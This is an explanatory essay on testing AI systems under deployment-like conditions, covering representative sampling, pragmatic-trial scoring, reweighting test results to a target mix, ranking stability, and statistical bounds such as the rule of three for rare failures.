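# Testing AI systems under deployment-like conditions, and the circumstances such tests leave out

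## What it means to test an AI system under deployment-like conditions

An AI system is deployed when it is put into use. Its users may be the public, as with a chatbot, a bank's customers, as with a support assistant, or only the developer's own staff. Before deployment, developers usually run an evaluation suite, a collection of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring what the system does with each. In a deployment-like evaluation, the inputs, tools, users and conditions resemble those in real use. Some of these evaluations also have an inclusive design, meaning that they place few restrictions on which users, tasks and settings can be included. Even a very inclusive test leaves out some circumstances, and the usefulness of its result depends a good deal on which ones.

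Most test suites are quite unlike deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the industry's usual pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real user prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. A score on such prompts is weak evidence about ordinary use. Suppose a suite holds 1,000 prompts that tripped up an earlier model, and a candidate model (one being tested before a decision on its release) replies badly to 200 of them, a 20% failure rate. If prompts of that sort make up one in 10,000 of the requests users send, they account for two bad replies per 100,000 requests. The other requests could add none or bring the total to 100, and the suite provides no evidence either way.

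A test score may not even show whether a behaviour became more or less common from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues examined this across several GPT-5-series releases using Challenging Prompts, a set OpenAI keeps of real requests that had earlier drawn bad behaviour from a model. They compared changes in scores on this set with changes in the rates of disallowed content in actual ChatGPT use. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores moved in the right direction 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

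### How often, and whether at all

A developer may want to know the prevalence of some behaviour, meaning the share of replies or conversations in which it occurs once ordinary people are using the system. Hard prompts are still useful for a different question, such as whether anyone could get the model to help make a poison, however seldom people try. Williams and colleagues treat these as two intertwined goals of pre-release testing: estimating how often misbehaviour will happen, and stress-testing the model in situations that are very unlikely to arise.

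Estimating how often a system fails requires different cases from finding out whether it can be made to fail. To estimate a frequency, the tester needs cases in roughly the proportions in which they occur in use, and most of them will be dull. A stress-tester looks for the cases most likely to break something. So a sample of ordinary conversations large enough to measure the common failures may contain no requests about poisons, while a determined adversary might find a way past the model's safeguards in an afternoon and still not know whether any customer will ever stumble on it. People misread one kind of result as the other when they quote a failure rate on adversarial prompts as though it applied to the average user, or take a random sample with no failures as proof that nobody can break the model.

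### Target conditions

A rate is always measured over some set of cases. The target conditions of an evaluation are the users, tasks, settings and period it should support a conclusion about, and a test can match only some of these.

Take a customer-service assistant at a bank. Its users are whichever customers open the chat, its tasks are whatever they want done, its setting includes the bank's live computer systems, and its period is the months after release. Nubank, a large digital bank in Brazil, has an assistant of this kind for problems with bank cards. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested versions of it on synthetic customers played by a language model, and compared 1,000 of the resulting conversations with 4,000 real ones. (Two of the authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.)

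The synthetic conversations matched the real ones fairly well on tasks. A measure of textual similarity placed them closer to the real conversations than to an off-topic control, though that is a low bar. But the synthetic customers wrote much more than the real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real conversations, compared with 22% of the synthetic ones. About 15% of synthetic customers wrote 200 words or more, compared with 0.1% of real customers. An assistant that handles a fully explained problem well may do worse when a customer writes only four words with no punctuation.

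The test setting only partly matched deployment. Whenever the assistant called a tool that would have changed something in the bank's systems, the simulator supplied a made-up answer, so the test did not cover how those systems behaved, their delays or any side effects. Alcobaça and colleagues also checked the simulator against records of an earlier assistant, Card Delivery, before using it on that assistant's successor, Card Management, which handles a wider range of requests.

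These gaps did less harm because Nubank wanted only to pick out versions worth trying on real customers, and the simulation could do that without reproducing the figures from live use. The same conversations would be a much less reliable basis for forecasting how many customers would fail to get a new card.

### Brunswik's representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik had a similar complaint about his own field in the 1940s. Psychologists sampled people with care, but then put them in one or two situations of the experimenter's choosing and generalised as if the situations did not matter. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, illustrates Brunswik's charge of a "double standard" with research on how well people judge one another's traits. A study might have several hundred people judge the same person, and its conclusions would still be about people's ability to judge others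 in general.

Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which researchers sample situations, as they sample participants, from the population to which they want to generalise. Hammond states the accompanying rule that results extend only to the circumstances or objects the researcher has sampled. The rule concerns external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks, settings and times other than those studied.

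Brunswik tried the method himself in a 1944 study, which Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) recount in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. An experimenter followed one student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random intervals, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. That gave 180 situations and one participant. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, describes this as rotating the usual data table by 90 degrees, so that the rows are situations instead of people. Tests of AI models tend to have this shape already, with one model and thousands of prompts, so their value depends almost entirely on how the prompts were chosen. Brunswik warned experimenters against oversampling very improbable situations, which adversarial test suites do on purpose, and against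 inventing situations that do not exist, which careless synthetic suites can easily do.

Critics said that sampling situations was impossible or impractical. Hammond replied that recordings would solve much of this problem, since a researcher studying weather forecasters, for example, can replay their radar tapes. AI developers are well placed to do the same because they have logs of production traffic (the real requests users send to a released system, with its replies), which they can replay to a new model.

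Deciding which population the situations should come from is harder. Brunswik conceded that his own 1944 study lacked a precise answer, and "ordinary use" of a chatbot is no clearer. Williams and colleagues sampled evenly from user messages, so a conversation with forty messages had forty chances of being selected, while a single-message conversation had one. Sampling evenly from users would give a different picture of the same product. The right choice depends on what the figure is for.

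Other psychologists objected that they did not want to generalise beyond the laboratory, only to test a hypothesis under suitable conditions. Hammond thought the two sides had reached an impasse. For AI testing, the objection seems right when a stress-tester only wants to know whether a safeguard can fail, since that doesn't require a representative sample, but it doesn't help someone who wants to estimate a failure rate.

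Taken literally, Brunswik's rule is also too strict for any developer to follow, because nobody can sample next month's users. Any forecast must also assume something about how next month will resemble the sampled period.

AI researchers more often use another of Brunswik's terms, "ecological validity", but usually not in his sense. Brunswik meant a correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. In an example from Dhami and colleagues, a judge is deciding on bail, and the ecological validity of the defendant's community ties is how well they predict whether the defendant will abscond. In the loose modern sense, a study is ecologically valid if it resembles real life. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, use the term this way when they criticise benchmarks for favouring quantity of data over naturalness and relevance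 to practical use. So does *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks whose checklist explains ecological validity with the question "would a person really use a model in this way?"

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defends the newer usage of "ecological validity" and rightly notes that words change their meanings, but it complains that researchers use the term as a "checkbox" for their own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. A more serious problem is that the term has become less precise. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, note that researchers seldom explain which definition they mean or how they judged a study against it, and recommend naming the particular context of interest instead. A test can be lifelike in every detail and still be unrepresentative. For example, a thousand convincing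 conversations between a bank's AI assistant and furious customers would count as realistic, since furious customers do write to banks, but they would give a badly wrong estimate of how the assistant treats everyone else.

### Pragmatic trials and the PRECIS-2 domains

In 1967 Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch addressed the same difficulty in medicine by distinguishing "explanatory" trials, which aim at understanding, from "pragmatic" trials, which aim to choose between treatments. Their example, retold in *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*, was a drug that patients would take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make a tumour more sensitive to it. An explanatory trial delays radiotherapy by 30 days in both groups, so that only the drug differs. A pragmatic trial compares the drug followed by radiotherapy with immediate radiotherapy, because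 that is the choice doctors face. If waiting does more harm than the drug does good, the drug could help in the explanatory trial and still be the worse choice in the pragmatic one.

The two approaches also select patients differently. In an explanatory trial, investigators choose the patients most likely to reveal a difference. In a pragmatic trial, they start from the patients to whom they intend to apply the result. An adversarial test of an AI model resembles an explanatory trial in that testers also choose cases for what they are likely to reveal, but they are trying to find the model's worst behavior rather than a treatment's best results.

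Schwartz and Lellouch accepted that most real problems mix explanatory and pragmatic elements. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) provides a way to grade the mixture. It lists nine domains of trial design, and the trial team scores each from 1 (very explanatory, ideal conditions) to 5 (very pragmatic, usual conditions). The tool was designed for medicine, but its domains apply fairly easily to an AI assistant.

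| Domain | Question for a trial team | Possible counterpart for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are participants to those who would get the treatment in usual care? | Do confused, rude and very brief users enter the test? |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants? | Do users come by themselves, or for payment? |
| Setting | How different is the place from usual care? | Are the product, language and country the same? |
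| Organisation | Does delivery need extra staff, skill or resources? | Does the test version have extra computing power or staff on call? |
| Flexibility (delivery) | How closely does the protocol prescribe what providers do? | Does a script fix which tools the assistant uses, and when? |
| Flexibility (adherence) | How hard does the trial push participants to comply? | May users ignore advice, change the subject or leave? |
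| Follow-up | How much closer is the monitoring than usual? | Does anyone question users more than the product would? |
| Primary outcome | How much does the outcome matter to participants? | Does the score reflect whether the user's problem went away? |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data enters the analysis? | Do abandoned conversations count? |

Two trials show how the scale rates eligibility. A British trial of treatments for Bell's palsy required a senior hospital specialist to confirm each case, though family doctors normally diagnose this facial weakness by themselves, so Loudon and colleagues suggest a 2. A South African trial on lung disease gets a 5. Rural clinics had no standard breathing tests, so the trial accepted everyone aged 15 or over with suspected asthma on a crude clinical diagnosis.

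The score measures how close a trial is to usual care, which is not quite the same as having few exclusions. A trial is no less pragmatic for leaving out patients who would never receive the treatment anyway, or for running only in the most specialised intensive care units if its results are meant for those units. Recruiting too widely can also make a trial less like usual care. In interviews for *Improving the relevance of randomised trials to primary care*, people who use trial evidence wanted few exclusions, but some worried that very intensive recruitment brings in patients who would not normally seek treatment. An AI company that lets anyone try a prototype runs the same risk, because the people who accept will include many enthusiasts and few of the customers who only want their card.

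### How circumstances go unrepresented

Unrepresented circumstances are conditions of the target deployment that have no counterpart in the test. They can be missing because a rule excludes them, because chance left them out of the sample, or because they do not exist yet, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Even very large samples exclude some cases by rule, though readers can at least see a rule that is written down. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, business customers on the Enterprise plan, traffic from outside software, and the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, they also dropped every conversation with a file attachment. Some of these rules protect privacy and should stay. But someone who uploads a contract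 probably wants different things from someone who types a question, and adding ten million more conversations without attachments would not show how the model handles contracts. Medical trials make similar exclusions. Loudon and colleagues mention pregnant women, people over 65 and homeless people as groups that trialists leave out for convenience rather than because the treatment is not meant for them.

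Omission by chance occurs when a test could have included a case but happened not to. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If such failures occur independently, a random sample of one million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing at least one. A larger sample makes this kind of omission less likely, though the size needed can be impractical.

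No sample of past use, however large, can cover circumstances that do not yet exist. New applications, world events and new connections to outside services all change what people ask of a system, and a more capable model may attract requests that people did not send to the old one. A sample from August that lacks the Christmas rush is a milder case, better classed as an exclusion by date, since last year's records may cover it. The clearest cases involve a new affordance, meaning something the system can now do in its environment, such as run code or send mail. The fourth version of Nubank's Card Delivery assistant added a tool for updating a customer's registered address, so no earlier conversation could show the assistant using that tool and sending a card to the wrong address.

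## When a result carries over to users, tasks and settings outside the sample

Nubank's address-changing tool was new, but customers presumably kept asking for most of the same things as before. Developers are often in this position. They have test results for familiar kinds of request and want to know how a product will perform when those requests come in different proportions, alongside a few kinds that nobody has tested.

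Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use "generalisation" to mean applying a test score to further cases from the same source. This is safe if the test data are independent of the model, form a random sample from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. They use "extrapolation" to mean applying the score to other tasks or data, which requires separate evidence that performance holds up under the change.

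### Reweighting a test to match its target

If only the mix of cases differs, a tester can sort the cases into types, measure the failure rate within each type, and recombine the rates:

target failure rate = sum over case types of (the type's share of the target × its failure rate in the test)

The formula is correct if two assumptions hold. The first, called overlap, is that every type of case in the target had some chance of appearing in the test. The second is that the failure rate within each type stays the same in the new setting. Statisticians call a violation of the second assumption "concept drift".

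Suppose 80% of a test is chat, where the model fails 1% of the time, and 20% is tool use, where it fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate on the test is 1.8%. The product will be 40% chat, 50% tool use and 10% something untested, such as voice calls.

| Case type | Share of test | Failure rate in test | Share of target | Contribution to target failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 1% | 40% | 0.4 points |
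| Tool use | 20% | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| Voice calls | 0% | unknown | 10% | 0 to 10 points |
| Total | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 2.9% to 12.9% |

Failures in chat and tool use alone bring the overall failure rate to 2.9%, well above the reported 1.8%, although the model has not become worse at anything. Voice calls add nothing if the model never fails on them and 10 points if it always does. Without further assumptions, the total could be anywhere from 2.9% to 12.9%, and testing another million chat and tool-use cases would not narrow this range.

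The same calculation can be done case by case. In a test of 1,000 cases, each chat counts as half a case (0.4 divided by 0.8) and each tool-use case as two and a half (0.5 divided by 0.2). The 8 chat failures then count as 4 and the 10 tool-use failures as 25, for a total of 29 in 1,000. The weight for a voice call would be 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined because the test has no voice calls and so no overlap with that part of use. Large weights make an estimate less precise. Ten tool-use failures account for most of the 2.9%, and its standard error is about 0.8 points, nearly twice that of the original 1.8%.

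A range may be enough for a decision. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, suggest asking whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. A developer who can tolerate a 15% failure rate can release the product, while one who can tolerate only 2% should not. A developer with a limit of 5% needs to know whether the model fails on more than 21% of voice calls. About fifty trial calls would probably answer that, unless the true rate is close to 21%.

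The stability assumption is harder to check because the test data may not show that it has been violated. For example, Nubank's synthetic customers were terse less often than its real ones (22% against 89%). Suppose the assistant fails 8% of terse customers and 2% of the others. The failure rate would then be 3.3% in the simulation and 7.3% among real customers. A tester who had sorted the conversations only by task would conclude that card requests had become harder.

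The remedy is to sort by message length as well. Finer sorting makes the stability assumption more believable, but it makes overlap less believable because each type has fewer cases and eventually some have none. The types should also be things that the new model cannot change. Conversation length, for example, fails this test because the shares would come from the old model's logs, and a new model that solves problems in one reply would change them.

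Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability generalizes this reasoning. A researcher states, usually with a causal diagram, which mechanisms differ between the study and the target and which are the same, then works out whether the available data determine the quantity of interest in the target. Reweighting is the special case in which only the mix of types differs. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the answer depends on the researcher's assumptions, and that under some assumptions the evidence is not enough to determine the effect in the target.

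### When the evidence settles a decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a strict criterion for acting on a test. The evidence is sufficient for a decision only if every system with the same evidence would warrant the same action. Suppose two assistants both fail on 1% of chats and 5% of tool-use cases, but one fails on 2% of voice calls and the other on 60%. Their overall failure rates are 3.1% and 8.9%, so a developer with a 5% limit should release the first and hold back the second. A test that covers only chats and tool use would give identical results for both, so it is not sufficient for this decision.

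Any average, ranking or confidence interval computed only from the test results will be the same for both assistants, so more sophisticated statistics cannot tell them apart. The developer has to measure something new or rely on an assumption, for instance that voice calls pass through the same software as chat and fail at similar rates.

Mansouri and Arai demonstrated the problem in an artificial setting. They represented each candidate as a point in an eight-dimensional space and each measurement as a reading along one direction. Their four benchmark measurements covered only three independent directions, and the quantity that mattered for deployment lay partly, and sometimes mostly, outside those three directions. They then applied conformal prediction, a standard method that puts intervals around predictions so that a chosen share of the intervals, here 95%, contain the true value. The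 intervals contained it 94.98% of the time for the quantities the benchmark measured, but 10.07% of the time for the unmeasured deployment quantity. When they calibrated on the deployment quantity itself, coverage rose to 94.42%.

The fall to 10.07% depends on the size of the blind spot that Mansouri and Arai built into their space, so it does not indicate how badly a test of a chatbot would mislead. But the simulation does show that good calibration on one quantity does not protect against error on another. Perfect measurement is not enough either, since even with no benchmark error, their method could reach a verdict with certainty on only 45.4% of candidates when the blind spot was largest.

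Mansouri and Arai's real data came from toxicology, materials science and images of handwritten digits, with no language models, but the data are still useful for judging how much the strict criterion matters in practice. In Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests on chemicals, they used seven test results as evidence to decide the result of another test. They sorted the compounds into groups with identical evidence and reported that 97.9% were mixed, meaning that some compounds in the group needed one decision and some the other. Even so, going with the majority in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of compounds.

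Mansouri and Arai could reduce this error rate to 0.027%, but only by running the missing test on nearly every compound. By their figures, that was worthwhile if one test cost less than about 1.2% as much as one wrong decision. In a second dataset, on materials, the majority rule was wrong 20.3% of the time, and the extra measurements were worth far more. So a developer who finds that a benchmark is incomplete still needs to ask how often the obvious decision would be wrong and how much a mistake would cost.

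### Correcting for raters who differ or drop out

Many evaluations depend on people's ratings of a system's replies, and the raters may differ from the system's users. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older women, while online crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population. The replies under test may also differ from those in real use. Some raters never finish, because they fail an attention check or give up, perhaps on the most unpleasant material.

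Guerdan and colleagues correct for all of this with the help of AI personas. They prompt a language model to rate each reply as a person of a certain age, sex and background might. They then train a second model to predict human ratings, using the persona's rating as one of its inputs, and combine its predictions with the real ratings:

estimate = average predicted rating in the target + weighted average of (real rating − predicted rating) in the test

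The weights work as in the voice-call example, with an adjustment for drop-out. If older women make up 10% of the raters but 30% of the target, and half of them finish, each of their completed ratings counts six times (three for the difference in share, doubled for the drop-out). If the predictions for the target average 70 out of 100, and real raters' scores are, after weighting, 4 points lower than predicted, the estimate is 66.

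Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it can still work when either its predictions or its weights are faulty. Good predictions leave little to correct, and when the predictions are poor, the correction can still remove their error if the weights are good. More exactly, the product of the prediction error and the weight error has to shrink fast enough as the sample grows.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on three datasets in which they controlled the differences between test and target. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 100% of the time on wholly synthetic data, 93% of the time on conversations from the PRISM dataset, and 86% of the time on those from DICES. The figures for RePPI, a recent method that doesn't correct for such differences, were 56%, 66% and 40%. The estimator did much better than RePPI, but GPT-5 had produced the "human" ratings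 for PRISM. Only DICES had ratings from real people, and on that dataset the intervals contained the true average less often than the intended 95%.

Coverage got worse when the test and target populations differed greatly, and when the personas imitated human raters poorly. On both PRISM and DICES, the intervals were reliable once the correlation between persona and human ratings reached about 0.65. GPT-5's persona ratings on DICES had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, though several real models did about as well as artificial personas with a correlation of 0.6.

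The estimator also depends on both of the assumptions behind reweighting. Personas don't make up for a lack of overlap. A language model can play a type of user whom nobody recruited and produce a rating, but researchers can't correct that rating without real ratings from such users. Drop-out causes a similar problem if people leave for unrecorded reasons that also affect how they would have rated the replies.

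### Rankings and levels

A team that only wants to choose the better of two models doesn't need an accurate failure rate. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares a benchmark used for this purpose to a compass, which has to point in the right direction, and contrasts it with a certificate, for which the level of the score has to be meaningful.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, is the classic evidence that image-recognition models can keep their ranking on a new test set even when their scores change. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for most of a decade. Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to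 check them under the same instructions.

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, which they equate to roughly five years of progress in the field. The order of the models hardly changed. The leading model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, a much older model, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

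The slope is evidence against the explanation that years of competition had produced models tuned to the old images. If that were so, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the old accuracies almost exactly. A small difference in how people selected the photographs was enough to change accuracy by more than ten points, which should worry anyone who wants to forecast a failure rate.

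Freiesleben and Zezulka review this study and later ones on other image collections and conclude that ImageNet supports inferences about rankings much better than inferences about absolute error rates. Koyejo agrees but calls the 2019 result "a proof of possibility", since the new images came from the same task as the old ones. Moving from testing to deployment often changes the task too.

Reweighting test results to match the product's mix of uses can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A fails on 1% of chats and 5% of tool-use cases, and model B on 2% and 3%. On the test described earlier, with its 80% chat, A looks better, at 1.8% against 2.2%. In the product, with 40% chat and 50% tool use, those two types contribute 2.9 percentage points to A's failure rate and 2.3 to B's, so B is ahead before voice calls are counted. A ranking is sure to survive any change in the mix only when one model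 is at least as good on every type. The ImageNet order may have been so stable because the better classifiers were better at nearly every kind of picture.

Small gaps between models can reverse even when the task stays the same. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored language models on five benchmarks using only items that did not seem to favour particular model families. The overall rankings changed little (rank correlations were 0.900 to 0.948, where 1 means an identical order), but the order of nearly tied models often depended on the choice of items. They advise against reading much into a lead of less than one point without evidence that it holds when the items change.

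Misleading cues can even reverse how models rank. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by using the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies heavily on the tube can outscore its rivals on familiar X-rays and then do worse on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reproduces such a reversal with images of digits whose colour usually, but not always, matched the label. When the training data also contained wrong labels, the models that were more accurate on familiar images were less accurate once the link with colour weakened. With clean labels, or if training stopped early, higher accuracy on familiar images went with higher accuracy on the new ones, as it usually does.

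Some models have also been trained more for a particular kind of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that two mathematics benchmarks rank models differently when the models are tested without preparation, but much more similarly after every model has had the same preparation. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own work would therefore do better to compare candidates after adapting them.

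Rankings are least dependable when the test and the eventual use are different kinds of task. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places in the rankings between tests of common sense and practical tasks, though the models were mostly small and dated from 2022 to 2024. In a 2025 competition for AI agents that do industrial maintenance work, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13 on the part about carrying out tasks (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*).

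That figure rests on 13 entries, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) puts its 95% interval at roughly −0.64 to +0.45, so a moderate positive correlation remains possible. On the planning part, with 20 entries, the correlation was 0.69 and scores fell by 11.3 points, which looks much more like the ImageNet result. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites the ImageNet study as evidence that rankings do not carry over, although that study found nearly the opposite. The competition is a reason to check whether a ranking carries over to hidden tasks, but it does not show that agent rankings are worthless.

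### Whether anyone can know the deployment distribution

Reweighting requires a figure for each type's share of the target, and the 40%, 50% and 10% in the worked example were made up. Mukundan and colleagues argue that for open-ended conversation such figures often have no proper basis. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible conversations is no evidence that future conversations will follow it. Past conversations alone don't reveal the process that will produce the next ones, because what people type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the design of the interface and the work they are doing. A new release can change several of these at once.

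They conclude that a claim such as "this model fails once in 10,000 conversations" needs a substantive argument connecting the test to future use. Without one, an average score cannot be defended as a guarantee. They accept that such an argument may be possible for a bounded workflow, so it is easier to make for a bank's card-replacement assistant than for a general chatbot. When testers have no such argument, they recommend narrower claims based on particular scenarios or a range of plausible environments.

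A forecaster could reply that nobody needs to justify the distribution in advance, because people can check forecasts afterward. Weather forecasters cannot prove that tomorrow's weather comes from a known distribution, but people trust them because of their record. An AI developer can likewise write down a predicted failure rate before release and compare it with the observed rate a month later, as Williams and colleagues did for several GPT-5-series releases.

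Mukundan and colleagues do not address this reply directly, but they remark that a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds. That is a fair objection to one successful forecast but a much weaker one to a long run of them, since a method that keeps predicting the behaviour of new releases presumably reflects something stable about how people use the product. The reply seems to succeed for common failures in a product that changes gradually, and in those cases a good record can be the substantive argument that Mukundan and colleagues ask for.

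Judging forecasts by their track record works less well for a new product, which has no record. By the time anyone can check its first forecast, the failures have already happened to real users. Koyejo makes a related point that regulators, unlike product teams, often cannot run a pilot and watch the results before deciding. The method also works less well for very rare failures, because a developer might wait years for enough of them to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

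A forecast can be right by accident. Suppose that a developer, leaving voice calls aside, predicts 2.9 points of failures from chat and tool use and then observes exactly that. The chat failure rate might have risen from 1% to 3.5% while the tool-use rate fell from 5% to 3%, which gives the same total. The method would then have been wrong about both types, and the error would show up in the total when the mix next changed. The developer could catch this earlier by comparing the forecast with the outcome separately for each type, if it can sort live conversations in the same way as the test.

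Applying a record of good forecasts to the next release is also an extrapolation. Ten accurate forecasts for a chat assistant are decent evidence that a forecast for an eleventh version with the same users and tools will be accurate, but much weaker evidence for the first version that can send money. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to demand an explicit statement of which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions a test covers. A developer who relies on past forecasts should state the same limits for those forecasts.

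## How much testing can say about rare failures

Even if a developer could draw a random sample of next month's conversations, with every user, task and setting in the right proportion, it could easily contain no example of a rare failure. How much the developer could learn from finding no failures would then depend mostly on the size of the sample.

### The rule of three

If a model fails in a share p of conversations, independently each time, the chance that n conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run becomes implausible, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

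(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that no failures in n independent cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it to check reports of operations without complications when the sample is larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above about 5%.

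If a test of 100,000 conversations finds no failures, the bound is 0.003%. A model that failed at that rate would produce three failures on average in a sample of that size, with a 95% chance of at least one. A service that handles a billion conversations could have 30,000 failures and still be within the bound.

Rarer failures are much harder to see. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in a sample of one million conversations is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. A 95% chance would take 30 million conversations.

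These figures assume that the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure) catches every failure. If it catches only half, the rule of three applies to the failures it would catch, so p/2 is below 3/n and p is below 6/n. For 100,000 conversations, the bound doubles from 0.003% to 0.006%. Even that bound is optimistic if the grader's misses follow a pattern. A grader might catch every rude reply and miss every wrong interest rate, in which case a clean result gives no bound on wrong interest rates, however many conversations it covers.

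The cases also have to be independent. If 100,000 conversations come from 1,000 customers, and the assistant's failures depend almost entirely on who the customer is, then the sample is equivalent to little more than 1,000 independent cases and the bound is closer to 0.3%.

### RAND's driving calculation

The classic statement of the problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmarks were the American accident rates per 100 million miles for 2013.

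| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

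The 275 million miles come from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover them. For comparison, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. (Waymo has since collected mileage on the larger scale, but while already carrying passengers.)

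A perfect record is also the case that requires the least driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years. This would take even longer with safer cars, because deaths would be rarer. Smaller improvements over human drivers also take more miles to demonstrate. To show a 5% improvement in the death rate, the cars would have to drive 215 billion miles.

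Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and would need to supplement road tests with simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. But their figures show that measuring crash rates takes much less driving than measuring death rates. Similarly, ordinary testing can measure a chatbot's common failures quite well, but not its rare ones. AI developers have an advantage over car makers because they can run millions of test conversations in parallel, though they still have to get realistic requests and grade the replies.

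Extra test miles help only if they cover the right conditions. On a mailing list for safety engineers, a member had calculated from RAND's graph that 100 cars could demonstrate an acceptable crash rate in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the miles must be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers' miles. A million miles on dry motorways would satisfy the formula but provide very little evidence about driving in snow.

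### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A tester who has found some failures may also want to know how many new kinds are still to come. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for questions of this sort while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

share of future cases that belong to unseen types ≈ number of types seen exactly once / sample size

A conversation's type is missing from the rest of the sample only if that type occurred exactly once. The formula therefore gives the share of conversations whose type would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next conversation is in nearly the same position, so this share estimates the chance that its type will be new.

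*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes a 2012 version of the formula that counts only the types of interest, which for a tester are the failures. Suppose a tester reads 10,000 of a bank assistant's conversations and finds 40 failures. In 20 the assistant invents a fee, in 12 it blocks the wrong card, in 3 it gives the wrong delivery date, and each of the other 5 is a kind of failure that appears only once. Dividing those 5 by the 10,000 conversations gives an estimate that about one in 2,000 future conversations will contain a kind of failure the tester has not seen.

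If the tester finds no failures, this version gives an estimate of zero, which is clearly too optimistic. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, avoids the problem by counting every type of program behaviour, not only errors. The estimated chance that the next test shows a new type of behaviour is then an upper bound on the chance that it reveals an error. Similarly, if 80 of the bank's 10,000 conversations are about topics that occur only once, roughly 0.8% of future conversations will be about new topics. Failures confined to new topics cannot be more common than that.

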